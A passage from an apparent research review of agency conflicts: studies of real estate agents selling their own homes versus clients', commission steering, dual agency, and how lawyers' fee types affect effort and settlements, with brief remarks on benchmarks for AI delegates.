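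Other studies found premiums of similar size. *Conflicts between principals and agents* (Rutherford, Springer and Yavas, 2005) found that agents' own houses sold for about 4.5 percent more than clients' houses, but no faster. *Evidence of Information Asymmetries in the Market for Residential Condominiums* (Rutherford, Springer and Yavas, 2007) studied apartments because they are more alike than houses, and found a premium of 3 to 7 percent. This is some evidence that hidden quality does not explain the whole premium, although apartments with the same floor plan can still differ in quality, for example in their kitchens. The apartment result also fits poorly with the Chicago data, where the gap was smaller among similar homes.

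### Hidden quality and the words in listings

A listing usually includes a short description by the agent, such as "new carpet, granite counters" or "needs some work". *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and Smith, 2018) argues that much of the premium on agents' own homes comes from features that these descriptions mention but the standard data omit.

Small features can inflate the estimated premium for agents' homes if those homes have them more often. Suppose new counters add 2 percent to a house's price, and the share of homes with new counters is 30 percentage points higher among agents' homes than among clients'. A regression that omits counters will overstate the agents' premium by 0.6 of a percentage point. Five such features would produce an apparent premium of 3 percent even if agents were not disloyal to their clients.

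Levitt and Syverson had included about 60 words and phrases that they chose themselves. Liu and colleagues let a statistical procedure choose from the 2,000 most frequent words in each city's listings. They couldn't try every combination, because 2,000 words have 2^2000 of them. Instead they used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises each word it uses. In simplified form, it chooses its estimates to minimise

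Σ(*p* − *p̂*)² + λ Σ|*θₖ*|

where *p* is the logarithm of a house's actual price, *p̂* is the predicted value, *θₖ* is the estimated effect of word *k* and λ sets the size of the penalty. A word that barely improves the predictions is not worth its penalty, so its estimated effect becomes exactly zero and it drops out.

If LASSO selected words only for how well they predict price, it might discard "new paint", which is a weak predictor of price but a good clue that an agent owns the house. The phrase's small effect on price would then remain in the agents' premium. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the selection twice, once to predict the price and once to predict whether the agent owned the house. They put every word that either run selected into an ordinary regression. This method, called double selection, picked about 600 words in each city.

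Phrases such as "new carpet" and "new paint" were more common in listings of agents' own homes, which suggests that agents spruce up their houses before selling. "Granite countertops" was associated with both agent ownership and a higher price, while "lake view" was associated only with a higher price.

The table gives the extra price for agents' own homes under different controls. The last two rows cover only occupied houses that sold at least twice, and compare sales of the same house.

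| Controls | Atlanta, 2007–2016 | Phoenix, 2000–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard features | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Standard features and Levitt and Syverson's words | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Standard features and double-selection words | 1.5% (not significant) | 1.7% |
| Same house, no words | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Same house and double-selection words | 2.0% (not significant) | 1.3% |

Comparing two sales of the same house removes the effect of permanent features, such as its view, but not of changes the owner made between the sales, such as a new kitchen. This may be why accounting for the words still reduces the gap in the last row.

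Adding 600 controls to a regression might shrink a real premium just by fitting noise. Liu and colleagues checked this by randomly shuffling the descriptions among the houses. The premium in occupied Phoenix homes stayed at 3.6 percent with the shuffled descriptions but fell to 1.5 percent with the real ones, so the number of controls alone doesn't explain the drop.

This result also undermines Levitt and Syverson's estimate that accounting for hidden quality would reduce their gap only to 3.4 percent. They assumed that unmeasured features are related to agent ownership in the same way as measured ones. In Phoenix, adding the double-selection words raised the share of price variation explained by less than 3 percentage points but cut the premium by more than half. Applying their method to those figures would give a premium of about minus 5 percent, which is hard to believe, so the method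 is too fragile to support either side.

### How much of the premium survives

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that "an agency problem does not exist" is stronger than their estimates support. In Phoenix, the remaining 1.7 percent difference is statistically significant and worth about $3,500 on a median house.

The Atlanta estimate of 1.5 percent has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, so the data are compatible with anything from a small discount to a premium of about 3.5 percent. That range includes zero, the Phoenix figure, and the 2.9 percent that Levitt and Syverson found when they compared homes sold by the same agent. Liu and colleagues report simulations in which their method reliably detects a premium of 1.5 percent in Atlanta, but with a standard error of 1.0 it would detect a true premium of that size only about a third of the time. The difference may arise because the simulations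 drew the random part of each price independently, while the reported standard error allows for correlation between sales by the same agent or in the same place and period.

The journal version, Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, also attributes the earlier premiums to omitted variables.

The Phoenix premium fell further, to 1.0 percent, when Liu and colleagues kept only occupied homes in neighbourhoods where agents had sold their own homes, and only listings by agents who had done so. In 2000–2003 it was 0.4 percent and not significant.

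Controlling for the words in a listing may also remove too much of the measured gap. The seller's agent writes the description, so it partly reflects her own work. If she mentions the granite counters in her own house but forgets them in a client's, the omission is a failure of fidelity, and controlling for the word "granite" hides some of its cost. Liu and colleagues found little sign of unequal effort in the length of the descriptions, which in Phoenix averaged 437 characters for agents' own homes and 426 for clients'. Most of the selected words also refer to features that a buyer can check.

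Advice about repairs is harder to classify. An agent who repaints her own house before selling it but never suggests this to clients has withheld useful knowledge. Controlling for the word "paint" in listings then also controls for the advice that clients didn't get.

### Slower sales as evidence

Levitt and Syverson found that agents' own homes in Chicago sold more slowly than their clients' homes, which fits the idea that agents talk clients into accepting early offers. They argued that if agents' homes were simply nicer in ways the data didn't record, or if agents worked harder to sell them, those homes should have sold faster.

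But the same regressions show that nicer houses do not always sell faster. Houses whose listings mentioned granite sold for about 9 percent more and took 12 days longer, while those with "gourmet" in the listing sold for 6 percent more and took nine days longer. Larger houses also took longer. But houses described as well kept sold faster, 13 days sooner for "immaculate" and 11 days sooner for "mint." Levitt and Syverson's argument is therefore evidence against the idea that agents' homes are merely better kept, but not against the idea that they have more expensive features. Agents' listings were also more likely than others on the same block to mention granite. The regression controls for granite when the listing mentions it, but not for similar luxuries that the listing omits.

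Researchers have also had difficulty finding the slower sales outside Chicago. Rutherford and colleagues found that agents' own houses sold no faster than clients' houses, but without the delay seen in Chicago. Liu and colleagues found differences of about two days or less in Atlanta and Phoenix once they included the double-selection words, and none was statistically significant over the full period. During the Phoenix housing bust, however, agents' own homes took about ten days longer to sell.

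Equal selling times do not show that agents serve their clients as well as themselves. Accepting an offer early shortens the time on the market and neglecting a listing lengthens it, so the two effects could cancel out while clients still get lower prices.

### Clients who compete with their own agent

Bian, Turnbull and Waller (2017), in *Client Externality Effects Of Agents Selling Their Own Properties*, found direct signs that agents neglect their clients while selling a house of their own. They treat the agent's own house as a listing with a very large commission. In their model, the agent works harder overall during that period but shifts effort away from her clients.

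The data covered 10,818 listings in central Virginia between 1999 and 2009. About 11 percent of the client listings were on the market at the same time as the agent's own property. In the main model, which estimates price and selling time together, these clients' houses sold for 1.3 percent less, or about $1,800, and took 55 percent longer, or about 64 days. The paper's abstract instead gives prices 1.8 percent lower and selling times 30 to 46 percent longer.

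This design compares clients' homes with other clients' homes, so the gap can't come from agents' taste in houses. The longer selling time appeared under several methods, including one that matched each affected house with a similar unaffected one. The lower price is less certain, because it was not significant in the matched sample and did not appear in an ordinary price regression for the whole period. The matching used features of the house and not of the agent, so it can't rule out that agents with their own house for sale are slower sellers in general.

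If the neglect is real, it complicates the comparison of an agent's own sales with her client sales, because some of those clients had their houses on the market while she was selling her own. Part of the 2.9 percent gap in Chicago could then come from temporary distraction, in which case clients who hired the same agent at another time would have lost less.

Agents may also market their own homes differently. *Why Disclose Less Information?* (Bian, Contat and colleagues, 2021) measured how much information Virginia listings contained, for example by counting photographs. More information usually went with better results, but for expensive, unusual homes, less information did. In the paper's model, leaving out some details can encourage buyers to visit a house they might otherwise have ruled out. Agents generally disclosed less about their own homes than about clients' homes, and least about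 their own expensive homes, where disclosing less works best.

Agents seem to have kept the better strategy, a sparse listing, for their own homes, though a client might mistake such a listing for laziness. Alternatively, clients may want full listings with many photographs, and agents give them what they ask for. The finding also suggests that a listing's wording is a limited guide to a home's quality, since an agent may leave out the best features of her own house.

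### Relatives and returning clients

Real estate agents can advise unlicensed relatives who are selling their own homes. Lopez (2021), in *Asymmetric information and personal affiliations in brokered housing transactions*, used data that identified such relatives. Sellers with a real estate licence got about 1.6 percent, or $3,200, more than other sellers. Sellers with a close personal tie to a licensed agent, such as a spouse, sibling or parent, got about the same premium.

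The 1.6 percent is close to the 1.7 percent that remained in Phoenix. The relatives' premium suggests that the gain comes from having an informed adviser on the seller's side, and that the seller need not be an agent to get it. Consistent with this, training in property appraisal widened the price differences and informative public records narrowed them.

Relatives' homes are an imperfect test, however, because an agent may have chosen and renovated the house her spouse owns, or helped her parents fix up theirs. Lopez also found signs that agents and their relatives use their information to time the market, which is a different skill from negotiating a good price for a house already on sale.

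A client might do worse with an agent who knows her well if the agent can use that knowledge against her. Shi and Xiao (2021), in *Agency Choice and Financial Consequences*, tested this with agency firms in Sydney, where buyers rarely have their own agents. They examined 136,898 pairs of consecutive sales of the same property. In 21 percent of them, the owner sold through the firm that had sold her the property, so the firm already knew both her and the house.

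These returning clients earned 1.1 to 1.4 percent less between purchase and sale than owners who switched firms. Shi and Xiao interpret this as firms using their knowledge for their own benefit. The loss was smaller for homes with valuable features missing from the standard data, perhaps because a firm that already knows such a home can sell it better.

Shi and Xiao adjusted for the fact that owners choose their firms, but some doubt remains because owners who return to a familiar firm may be people who shop around less and bargain less over offers. Shi and Xiao also acknowledge that their data lack many details of the properties, a weakness that Liu and colleagues found in earlier work. Still, Shi and Xiao's study extends the question beyond agents' own homes and gives a reason to doubt that repeat business keeps representatives loyal.

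### What sale prices cannot separate

Suppose an agent sells her own house for $203,200 and a client's apparently identical house for $200,000, a difference the size of the one Lopez found. She may have talked the client into taking a low offer, but three innocent explanations would also fit these prices.

The 140 percent discount rate makes ordinary impatience an unlikely explanation for the Chicago gap, but some clients may have been in a hurry because they had a new job in another city or a second mortgage to pay. A loyal agent would help such a client sell quickly. Agents also seem pickier about offers on their own homes. In the Virginia data of Bian and colleagues, 42 percent of agents' own listings ended without a sale, compared with 31 percent of clients' listings. Agents' own homes were also slightly less likely to sell in Chicago.

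These failed sales can also inflate the premium, because nearly all the price comparisons cover only houses that sold. They leave out an agent who holds out for a high price and then gives up, but include a client who has to accept a low price. The average sale price of agents' homes therefore makes holding out look more successful than it is.

The agent may instead have put money into her house. If she spent $2,000 on paint and carpets to get the extra $3,200, her net gain was $1,200. Sales records do not show such costs, or whether she suggested the same work to her client, who may have been unable to afford it.

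Finally, the client may have ignored good advice. Bono, Benefield and Allen (2021), in *Do As I Say and As I Do*, tried to separate this explanation from shirking by studying homes that owners rent out for income. Landlords are likely to have more experience of selling than ordinary homeowners, so they should recognise and follow good advice. They should therefore do as well as agents if the gap comes from clients ignoring advice, but worse if it comes from agents shirking. The researchers found no difference in price or selling time between agents' own rental properties and their clients', and concluded that shirking was not the main cause of the earlier gaps.

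The same result would appear if the earlier gaps came from hidden quality, since agents have less reason to install fine kitchens in homes they rent out. It would also appear if agents misled only clients who know too little to catch them. Like Levitt and Syverson, Bono and colleagues attribute the gaps to "information asymmetry", but they think the client's ignorance keeps her from following good advice, whereas Levitt and Syverson think it lets the agent give her bad advice. Sales records can't show which explanation is right, because they include the price the client accepted but not what her agent told her about it.

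## Home sales under flat fees, dual agency and low commissions

Other studies compare sales by ordinary owners under different arrangements with real estate agents, rather than comparing agents' own homes with their clients' homes. An owner can pay an agent a flat fee, sell without an agent, offer the buyer's agent less than the usual commission, or sell to a buyer whom her own agent also represents. If conflicts of interest affect sales, results should differ between these arrangements.

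But sellers are not assigned to these arrangements at random, and their own traits or circumstances could affect the price. For example, an owner who does without a full-service agent may be a confident negotiator, while one who sells to her agent's other client may be in a hurry.

### Selling without a full-service agent

A full-service agent suggests an asking price, advertises the house, shows it to buyers and negotiates. She also puts it on the multiple listing service, which many owners can't do themselves. Some agents will list a house there for a flat fee and leave the rest to the owner. The economists Bernheim and Meer put the usual flat fee at $200 to $900, compared with $12,000 for a seller's agent who charges 3 percent on a $400,000 house. Since the owner handles a flat-fee sale herself, studies that compare these sales with full-service ones are comparing an amateur who has no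 conflict of interest with a professional who has one.

Sellers who use flat-fee or discount agents get about the same price as other sellers. *Do Laws Influence the Cost of Real Estate Brokerage Services?* (Nanda, Clapp and Pancak, 2016) summarizes three studies. Levitt and Syverson, in separate work from their study of agents' own homes, found that houses listed with flat-fee agents sold for similar prices but took longer to sell. Wiley, Zumpano and Benefield found no significant difference in price and no delay. Rutherford and Yavas found that houses listed with discount agents, who charge less than the usual rate, also sold for similar prices, but they sold more slowly and were less likely to sell at all.

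The failed sales may make the cheaper agents' prices look better than they are, as they may for agents' own homes. The slower sales could mean that discount agents do less for their clients, or that buyers' agents avoid discount agents' listings.

Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné (2009) compared sales through agents with sales by owners who advertised on a local website in Madison, Wisconsin. Their data covered seven years, so they could compare repeat sales of the same home and multiple sales by the same household. These comparisons control for lasting differences between sellers, such as bargaining skill, but not temporary ones, such as a sudden need to move. They found that using an agent had no effect on the sale price.

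*Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?* (Bernheim and Meer, 2008) points out that the Madison comparison combines the effect of the agent's own work with the effect of the wider exposure a house gets from the multiple listing service. If that exposure raises prices, the rest of the agent's work must have lowered them by the same amount. But the Madison estimate is too imprecise to establish this.

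Bernheim and Meer studied a market in which all sellers get the same exposure to buyers. Stanford University owns the land under about 800 homes and lets only faculty and some senior staff buy them. Its housing office runs a free listing service that nearly all sellers use, whether or not they have an agent. The data covered 755 sales between 1980 and early 2008, including 133 through agents paid ordinary commissions.

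| What the comparison holds constant | Price difference when the seller used an agent |
|---|---|
| Year of sale | +43% |
| Also recorded features and neighbourhood | About 0% |
| Also the individual home | −5.9% |
| Also price trends for different kinds of home | −7.5% |
| Also how long the seller had lived there | −7.7% |

The first row resembles a national figure from the National Association of Realtors, the main American trade association for agents. In 2002, it reported that the median home sold through an agent fetched 37 percent more than the median home sold by its owner. At Stanford, the whole difference arose because agents sold larger and better homes. When Bernheim and Meer compared sales of the same home, they found that it sold for less through an agent. The lower price and the commission together would cost the seller of an average home nearly $100,000.

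Initial asking prices were also about 4 to 6 percent lower with an agent in the same-home comparisons, though these estimates are less certain. Much of the loss may therefore come from the agent's advice on the asking price. The evidence that agents sold Stanford homes faster is weak, because the difference shrank to a statistically insignificant 6 percent in the first same-home comparison.

To test whether people who hired agents were worse at bargaining, Bernheim and Meer looked at sellers who had also bought a campus home, usually within a year of the sale. As buyers, those who had used an agent to sell got about the same discount from the asking price as those who had not. But only 17 of these sellers had used an agent, and the test is weak evidence about people who were leaving the university and needed to sell quickly.

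The main estimate, a 7.7 percent loss, is also imprecise, with a standard error compatible with a true loss of anything from less than 1 percent to about 14 percent. Stanford is unusual because it has few eligible buyers, so an agent can add little by finding more. Bernheim and Meer reply that in other markets buyers' agents do most of the work of finding buyers, and that an owner selling without their own agent could still pay them to do it.

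### How much skill the client-work baseline contains

A comparison with owners who sell for themselves measures the difference between two quantities. Let *g* be the percentage by which an agent's skill would raise the price if she tried her best, and *d* the percentage that the client loses because she doesn't. The measured effect of hiring her is then roughly

*g* − *d*

A result of zero could mean that agents are loyal but no better at selling than homeowners, or that they are much better but withhold the benefit from their clients. The premium on agents' own homes, which gives a rough idea of *d*, is 1.7 percent in the Phoenix estimate and 2.9 percent in the same-agent estimate for Chicago. If *d* is in that range, a zero effect implies that *g* is also only 2 or 3 percent.

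The Stanford estimate is harder to explain this way. If *d* were 2.9 percent there, a loss of 7.7 percent would make *g* about minus 5 percent, so even an agent doing her best would get a lower price than a professor selling alone. More likely, the conflict of interest was unusually costly at Stanford, or the true loss was smaller than 7.7 percent.

Agents' results also differ less than their clients might expect. HousingWire, a trade news site, reported on Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta research covering 2.3 million single-family home sales in Charlotte, Minneapolis and Houston from 2000 to 2019. Agents who consistently got better prices than their competitors were very rare. They mattered most in slow markets, since even mediocre agents get several offers in busy ones. At Stanford, however, one agent got noticeably higher prices than the others.

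The researchers also found that houses listed by flat-fee agents sold for 1 to 4 percent more than those listed by agents on commission, so agents' similar results may not mean that nearly all of them are excellent. The co-founder of a startup building an AI buyer's agent told HousingWire that people who choose flat-fee agents probably already know how to sell a house. If so, some of the difference reflects the owners' skill, and a typical client who switched to a flat fee might do worse.

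The house prices that agents get for clients may therefore be a weak baseline, reflecting limited skill as well as divided loyalty. An AI delegate that matched full-service agents would match the prices many homeowners get by themselves once their house is listed. That would be a useful service, but poor evidence of expert negotiation. A designer who wants an expert standard could use the few agents who consistently do better, though their results may still include agency costs.

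Much of what clients pay an agent for does not show up in the sale price. Lily Shen, one of the Atlanta Fed researchers, stressed that the study did not measure the quality of agents' service. Agents show the house and explain the paperwork, and many sellers hire one because they fear making an expensive mistake. An agent who gets the same price the owner would have got, but saves the owner weeks of work, may deserve the fee without being a better negotiator.

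### Buyers' agents and low-commission homes

Before a 2024 legal settlement changed the rules, an American seller usually offered a commission to whichever agent brought the buyer. The buyer's agent could see the rate in the multiple listing service, but the buyer generally could not. Suppose two houses each cost $500,000, and one seller offers the buyer's side 2.5 percent while the other offers 2 percent. An agent who keeps 60 percent of the commission and gives her firm the rest would earn $7,500 from the first house and $6,000 from the second. She has a reason to engage in what economists call steering, which here would mean showing her client the first house even if the second would suit him better.

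In *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (2017), Barwick, Pathak and Wong examined whether buyers' agents' commissions affected home sales, using 653,475 listings from eastern Massachusetts between 1998 and 2011. About 59 percent of the listings offered the buyer's agent 2.5 percent, and 31 percent offered 2 percent. If buyers' agents ignored their own pay, a rate below 2.5 percent should not have affected the sale.

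In the most detailed comparison, homes with lower commission rates were 5 percentage points less likely to sell. The paper's abstract has this as 5 percent, but the estimate is in percentage points, and only 56 percent of the listings in that comparison sold. The low-commission homes that did sell took about eight days (12 percent) longer and sold for the same price as the others.

Patient sellers might choose low commissions and also refuse more offers, so their homes would sell more slowly or fail to sell more often even if agents didn't steer buyers away. Barwick and colleagues used a high asking price, relative to the home's features, as a sign of patience. Accounting for it reduced the gap in the chance of a sale between low-commission and other listings from 9 to 6 percentage points. The gap was 7 points when they compared listings by the same seller at different rates. The seller's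 patience seems to have had little influence on the rate, because most real estate offices had their own commission norms. The office, year, local market and type of property correctly predicted for 91 percent of listings whether the rate was low.

A low commission might also discourage the seller's own agent, who usually gets the same rate as the buyer's agent. *Conflicts of Interest and the Realtor Commission Puzzle*, an earlier working paper by Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2015), describes a test of this. The test grouped listings that had the same agent, year and property type and would pay the agent nearly the same amount. A $400,000 house at 2.5 percent and a $500,000 house at 2 percent both bring her side $10,000, so she has the same reason to work on each. Within these groups, homes that offered the buyer's agent a lower rate were still less likely to sell.

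Low-commission homes also did worse when more nearby homes offered high commissions. Buyers' agents would then have had more higher-paying homes to show, so this pattern supports the idea that they steered buyers away from low-commission homes. Unrecorded defects could still have made some low-commission homes harder to sell, but defects would probably have lowered the price too, and it hardly changed.

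In *Et Tu, Agent?*, Barry, Fried and Hatfield (2025) extended the evidence to the whole United States and looked for an earlier sign of steering. Buyers' agents watch for new listings and forward promising ones to their clients, so if they skip low-commission homes, fewer people should open those listings online. Barry and colleagues counted page views on Redfin, a property website, and found that low-commission listings got fewer views, even when the rate was only slightly below the local norm.

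Homes with the lowest commissions took 33 percent longer to sell nationwide. In a typical local market, they were also 75 percent more likely not to sell at all. If 10 percent of comparable homes failed to sell, 17.5 percent of these would. The 5-point gap in Massachusetts is much smaller in relative terms, at just over a tenth of the usual failure rate there. But Barwick and colleagues counted every commission rate below 2.5 percent as low, while the 75 percent figure applies only to the lowest commissions.

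Real estate groups deny that agents steer. They argue that agents have a legal duty to put clients first, and that buyers would leave an agent who showed them only high-commission homes. But having a duty doesn't mean agents obey it, and buyers can't easily object to not being shown a house they've never heard of. They may find it online themselves, which limits how much steering can achieve. Fried used to work for REX, a discount brokerage with an interest in the question, but the similar results from Massachusetts make it less likely that this connection explains the findings.

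A benchmark based on sale prices would miss steering. Low-commission homes in Massachusetts sold at prices no different from those of other homes, so a buyer's agent could hide a more suitable house from her client and still get a perfect score for negotiating the purchase of another. The client's loss is the difference between what the two houses are worth to him, which no sales record includes.

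### One firm on both sides

Dual agency gives the seller's agent a stronger reason to prefer a particular buyer. Suppose an agent is selling a house for a 5 percent commission, which she would split evenly with an outside buyer's agent. A buyer whom she also represents offers $400,000, and an outsider offers $420,000. Her side would earn $20,000 from her own buyer and $10,500 from the outsider. The seller would keep $19,000 more by accepting the outsider's offer, but the outsider would have to offer $800,000 for her side to earn the same $20,000.

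The buyer and seller often have different agents at the same firm. Han and Hong (2015), in *Understanding In-House Transactions in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry*, put such in-house deals, including those with a single agent, at about 20 percent of North American home sales. Many are innocent, because a large firm has many houses and buyers, and its agents may know which would suit each other. But firms often pay agents a bonus for selling in-house listings, so some buyers may end up with a worse match than they could have found elsewhere.

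To separate the two explanations, Han and Hong used differences in how agents share commissions with their firms. At a traditional firm, the agent gives the firm part of every commission, so the firm earns more when its agents represent both the buyer and the seller and has a reason to reward in-house sales. At a full-commission firm, an arrangement Munneke and Yavas had examined in 2001, the agent pays a fixed sum upfront and keeps the whole commission, so the firm has less reason to offer a bonus for in-house sales.

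The data came from one large metropolitan area between 2001 and 2009, when a new law required agents to tell clients in writing if their firm represented both sides. Before the law, buyers' agents at traditional firms were more likely to arrange in-house deals, especially when the seller offered a low commission, which made a bonus matter more. The law substantially weakened both patterns.

Agents choose their firms, and those at traditional firms may have had better in-house matches to offer, but that alone would not explain why the difference shrank when the law took effect. The argument fails only if something else changed at the same time and affected the two kinds of firm differently.

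Han and Hong then estimated how much each buyer would have valued homes listed by his agent's firm and by other firms, based on the features that buyers seemed to want. If a buyer chose an in-house home although an outside one would probably have suited him better, the model attributes the choice to his agent's promotion. By this method, buyers' own preferences explain 64.3 percent of in-house deals, and promotion probably explains the rest, about a third. Nobody observed what buyers would have thought of the homes they did not buy, so the estimate for promotion depends much more on the model than does the finding that agents responded to the law.

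Sellers seem to lose as well, but the amount is uncertain. Han and Hong describe a study of Hawaii by Gardiner, Heisler, Kallberg and Liu, who found that dual agency lowered prices and sped up sales. Both effects weakened after a 1984 law required full disclosure. The American Genius, a real estate news site, reported on another study in which dual agency lowered prices by about 1.7 percent overall. In that study, dual-agency sales in the first 30 days of the agent's contract fetched about 18 percent more than other sales, while those in the last 30 days fetched about 6 percent less.

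The early premium could arise because the agent already knows a buyer who badly wants that kind of house. By the last month of the listing, she risks losing it and any commission, so she may push the seller towards a buyer she already has. But a seller whose house has been on the market for months may also be tired of waiting, or may have a house that few people want. The average of 1.7 percent therefore combines good matches, possible disloyalty and sellers in a weak bargaining position.

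The largest analysis, the property website Zillow's *Selling with one agent on both sides cost home sellers $1.49 billion* (2026), drew on more than 15 million sales from 2023 to 2025, of which about 6.8 million met its criteria for studying dual agency. It counted a sale as dual agency only if the same individual agent represented both sides, which was true of 4.7 percent of the sales it analyzed. It divided each home's sale price by Zillow's automated valuation from three months before the sale, adjusted for price changes in the ZIP code. The median ratio was lower under dual agency, a difference worth about $2,165 per home.

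The $2,165 loss would be about 0.7 percent of a typical sale price. Zillow does not give this percentage, but it equates a 1.3 percent loss on homes sold outside the multiple listing service with about $4,230, which implies a typical price of around $325,000. The loss is small considering that the agent's side can double its commission by selling to its own buyer. Most dual agents may be restraining themselves, or better offers from outsiders may be rare.

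An automated valuation doesn't account for everything that affects the price. If owners of shabby homes more often accept a buyer whom their agent already knows, those homes would sell below their valuations even with a loyal agent. The same would be true if sellers accepted such buyers to get a quick and private sale. On the other hand, Zillow left out homes that were already listed three months before the sale, which removes many of the slow sales where the other study found the largest discounts. Zillow reports checking that this exclusion did not drive its results.

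The national total of $1.49 billion is less reliable than the loss of $2,165 per home. Dividing the total by the loss per home gives about 690,000 sellers, but 4.7 percent of 6.8 million sales is only about 320,000. More than half of the total therefore seems to come from applying the estimate to sales that did not meet Zillow's criteria.

Zillow also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It makes money by connecting home shoppers with agents, and a buyer who goes straight to the seller's agent has less need for that service. Its analysis criticizes private listings, which keep homes off public websites such as its own. Compass, a large brokerage that promotes private marketing, has published figures showing that its approach raises prices.

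For *Zillow Claims Off-Market Sellers Lost Over $1.3 Billion*, Garza (2026) asked two people outside Zillow to review the company's findings. Paul Carrillo, an economist at George Washington University, told RISMedia, the trade publication that ran the article, that the direction of the results was what economists would expect. But he warned that "very strong assumptions" lie behind the claim that sellers lost billions. Cory Tanzer, a Chicago broker whom Zillow's press release also quotes, thought Zillow's estimate for private sales was too low. His comments did not address dual agency.

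Zillow's comparison also leaves out commissions. The Consumer Federation of America (2021), an advocacy group that wants to prohibit dual agency, accepts it only when the agent greatly reduces her commission and acts as a neutral facilitator with both clients' full knowledge. On a $325,000 house, cutting the commission by 0.7 percentage points would offset the seller's estimated loss.

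## Lawyers' case records compared by fee type

Legal settlements, unlike house sale prices, are usually confidential. Researchers studying whether the way a lawyer is paid affects the client's result have had to rely on court files, interviews with lawyers and data from the few places where lawyers must report what their clients received. The simplest theory predicts that lawyers on contingent fees will do less work and settle for less than lawyers who charge by the hour.

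Douglas Rosenthal's 1974 book on sixty personal injury cases in New York was an early test of how fees affect lawyers' effort. Writing in 1985, Kritzer and colleagues knew of no other published evidence and thought the book appeared to support the view that contingent-fee lawyers put in too little work. Rosenthal advised clients to check that such lawyers spent enough time on their cases. But the sample is small and covers one kind of case in one city, and it offers little basis for comparison because injury clients rarely pay by the hour.

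### Hours worked on ordinary lawsuits

The Civil Litigation Research Project, funded by the US Justice Department, was much larger. Its researchers drew 1,649 cases at random from seven state and five federal courts. All had ended in 1978, and each involved at least $1,000 or a significant demand for something other than money. About two years after the cases closed, the researchers interviewed 1,382 of the lawyers involved by telephone, for about an hour each.

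Kritzer and colleagues used these interviews to compare hours worked. They excluded lawyers who could not say how long they had spent on the case or put a money value on it, leaving 371 who charged by the hour and 267 who charged contingent fees. Because the two groups handled different kinds of cases, they estimated separately for each group how hours depended on 30 factors, such as the complexity of the case and the number of documents the other side filed. They could then predict how long each kind of lawyer would spend on the same case.

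| Case | Hourly-fee lawyer | Contingent-fee lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hourly-fee case | 51 hours | 42 hours |
| Typical contingent-fee case | 48 hours | 51 hours |
| Average of all cases | 50 hours | 46 hours |

The only significant difference in hours was in cases worth $6,000 or less in 1978, or roughly $30,000 today. On a $6,000 case, a contingent-fee lawyer spent about seven fewer hours than an hourly lawyer would, a reduction of 22 percent. In larger cases, contingent-fee lawyers seemed, if anything, to work longer. The median state court case involved about $4,500, so the shortfall affected more than half of all suits for money.

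The seven hours matter to a client only if they affect her result. In a separate analysis, the researchers found no relationship between the hours a contingent-fee lawyer worked and the outcome, though they had not yet accounted for how hard the other side worked. Hourly clients may have paid for the extra hours without getting a better result.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the fee from the effect of which side the lawyer represents. Contingent-fee lawyers nearly always represent plaintiffs, while 71 percent of the hourly lawyers in the sample represented defendants. Each brief from the other side added about nine hours to an hourly lawyer's work but only about four to a contingent-fee lawyer's. Among hourly lawyers who represented plaintiffs, a brief also added only about four hours. The difference may therefore arise because defending a case requires longer replies,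 not because contingent-fee lawyers cut corners.

All these figures come from the lawyers themselves. Contingent-fee lawyers often keep no time records because they don't bill for their hours, so many were probably guessing about work finished two years earlier. The amount at stake was also the lawyer's own estimate of what the client should have been willing to accept. If a lawyer persuaded himself that a $12,000 claim was worth only $5,000, settled it quickly and gave the lower figure in the interview, the researchers would have compared his hours with those of lawyers on other $5,000 cases and understated his neglect.

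### Demands for something other than money

In *Fee Arrangements and Negotiation*, Kritzer reanalyzed the same interviews to see what lawyers had asked for. He classified up to three offers or demands that each lawyer remembered making.

| How the lawyer was paid | Only money | Money and something else | Only something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent fee | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| Hourly fee | 51% | 29% | 19% |
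| Flat fee, salary or other | 44% | 28% | 28% |

He illustrates the problem with an example from Carrie Menkel-Meadow, a law professor. Ms. Brown buys a used car that keeps breaking down, which makes her late for work until she loses her job. She sues the dealer, Mr. Snead, but she really wants a reliable car and her job back. Mr. Snead wants to keep his profit and her future business. He could give her another car from his lot with a long warranty, then repair the first one and sell it again.

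A contingent-fee lawyer can't take a one-third share of a settlement that consists of a car or a job. Suppose the replacement car is worth $6,000 to Ms. Brown, and Mr. Snead would otherwise pay $4,500 in cash. With a one-third fee, the cash would give her $3,000 and her lawyer $1,500, while the car would give her $6,000 and her lawyer nothing. She would still be $1,500 better off than with the cash if she took the car and paid the lawyer $1,500 from her savings, but many people choose a contingent fee because they have no savings. Kritzer argues that a lawyer who kept recommending such deals would soon go out of business unless somebody else paid her. Menkel-Meadow's example came from training material for legal aid lawyers, who do not depend on a share of what their clients recover.

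This matters for fidelity because the client may want something other than money. Ms. Brown's lawyer could win every dollar Mr. Snead was willing to pay and still fail her by never asking for the car, and a record of settlement amounts would not show the failure. An AI delegate scored only on dollars won could make the same mistake and still receive a perfect score.

Some of the gap arises before negotiations begin, because contingent-fee lawyers normally turn down cases that are unlikely to produce money. Kritzer partly allowed for this by keeping only cases whose stakes the lawyer could express in dollars. Among these, 78 percent of contingent-fee lawyers and 63 percent of hourly lawyers asked only for money, so the difference fell from 26 percentage points to 15. Purely non-monetary demands fell to 1 percent for contingent-fee lawyers and 5 percent for hourly lawyers. Part of the remaining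 gap could reflect the difference between plaintiffs' demands and defendants' offers.

Opposing lawyers seem well aware of the incentive. When Kritzer interviewed corporate lawyers in Toronto for another project, a partner at a hundred-lawyer firm told him that satisfying the other side's lawyer about his fee brings a settlement much closer. A lawyer for a large retailer also spoke of giving the opposing lawyer an incentive to settle. An offer designed to appeal to the opposing lawyer may suit that lawyer better than the client.

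### Settlements compared with trials

Hours and demands are indirect evidence of what clients lose, but Thomason's *Are Attorneys Paid What They're Worth?* (1991) compared amounts of money in New York workers' compensation claims. As summarized in *Contingency Fee Conflicts* (Calandrillo, Deliganis and Brocato, 2023), claimants with contingent-fee lawyers settled more often than claimants with no lawyer, and they received less. But when a claim went to a hearing, those with lawyers won more. Calandrillo and colleagues infer that lawyers who intend only to settle harm claimants, while those who go to a hearing help them.

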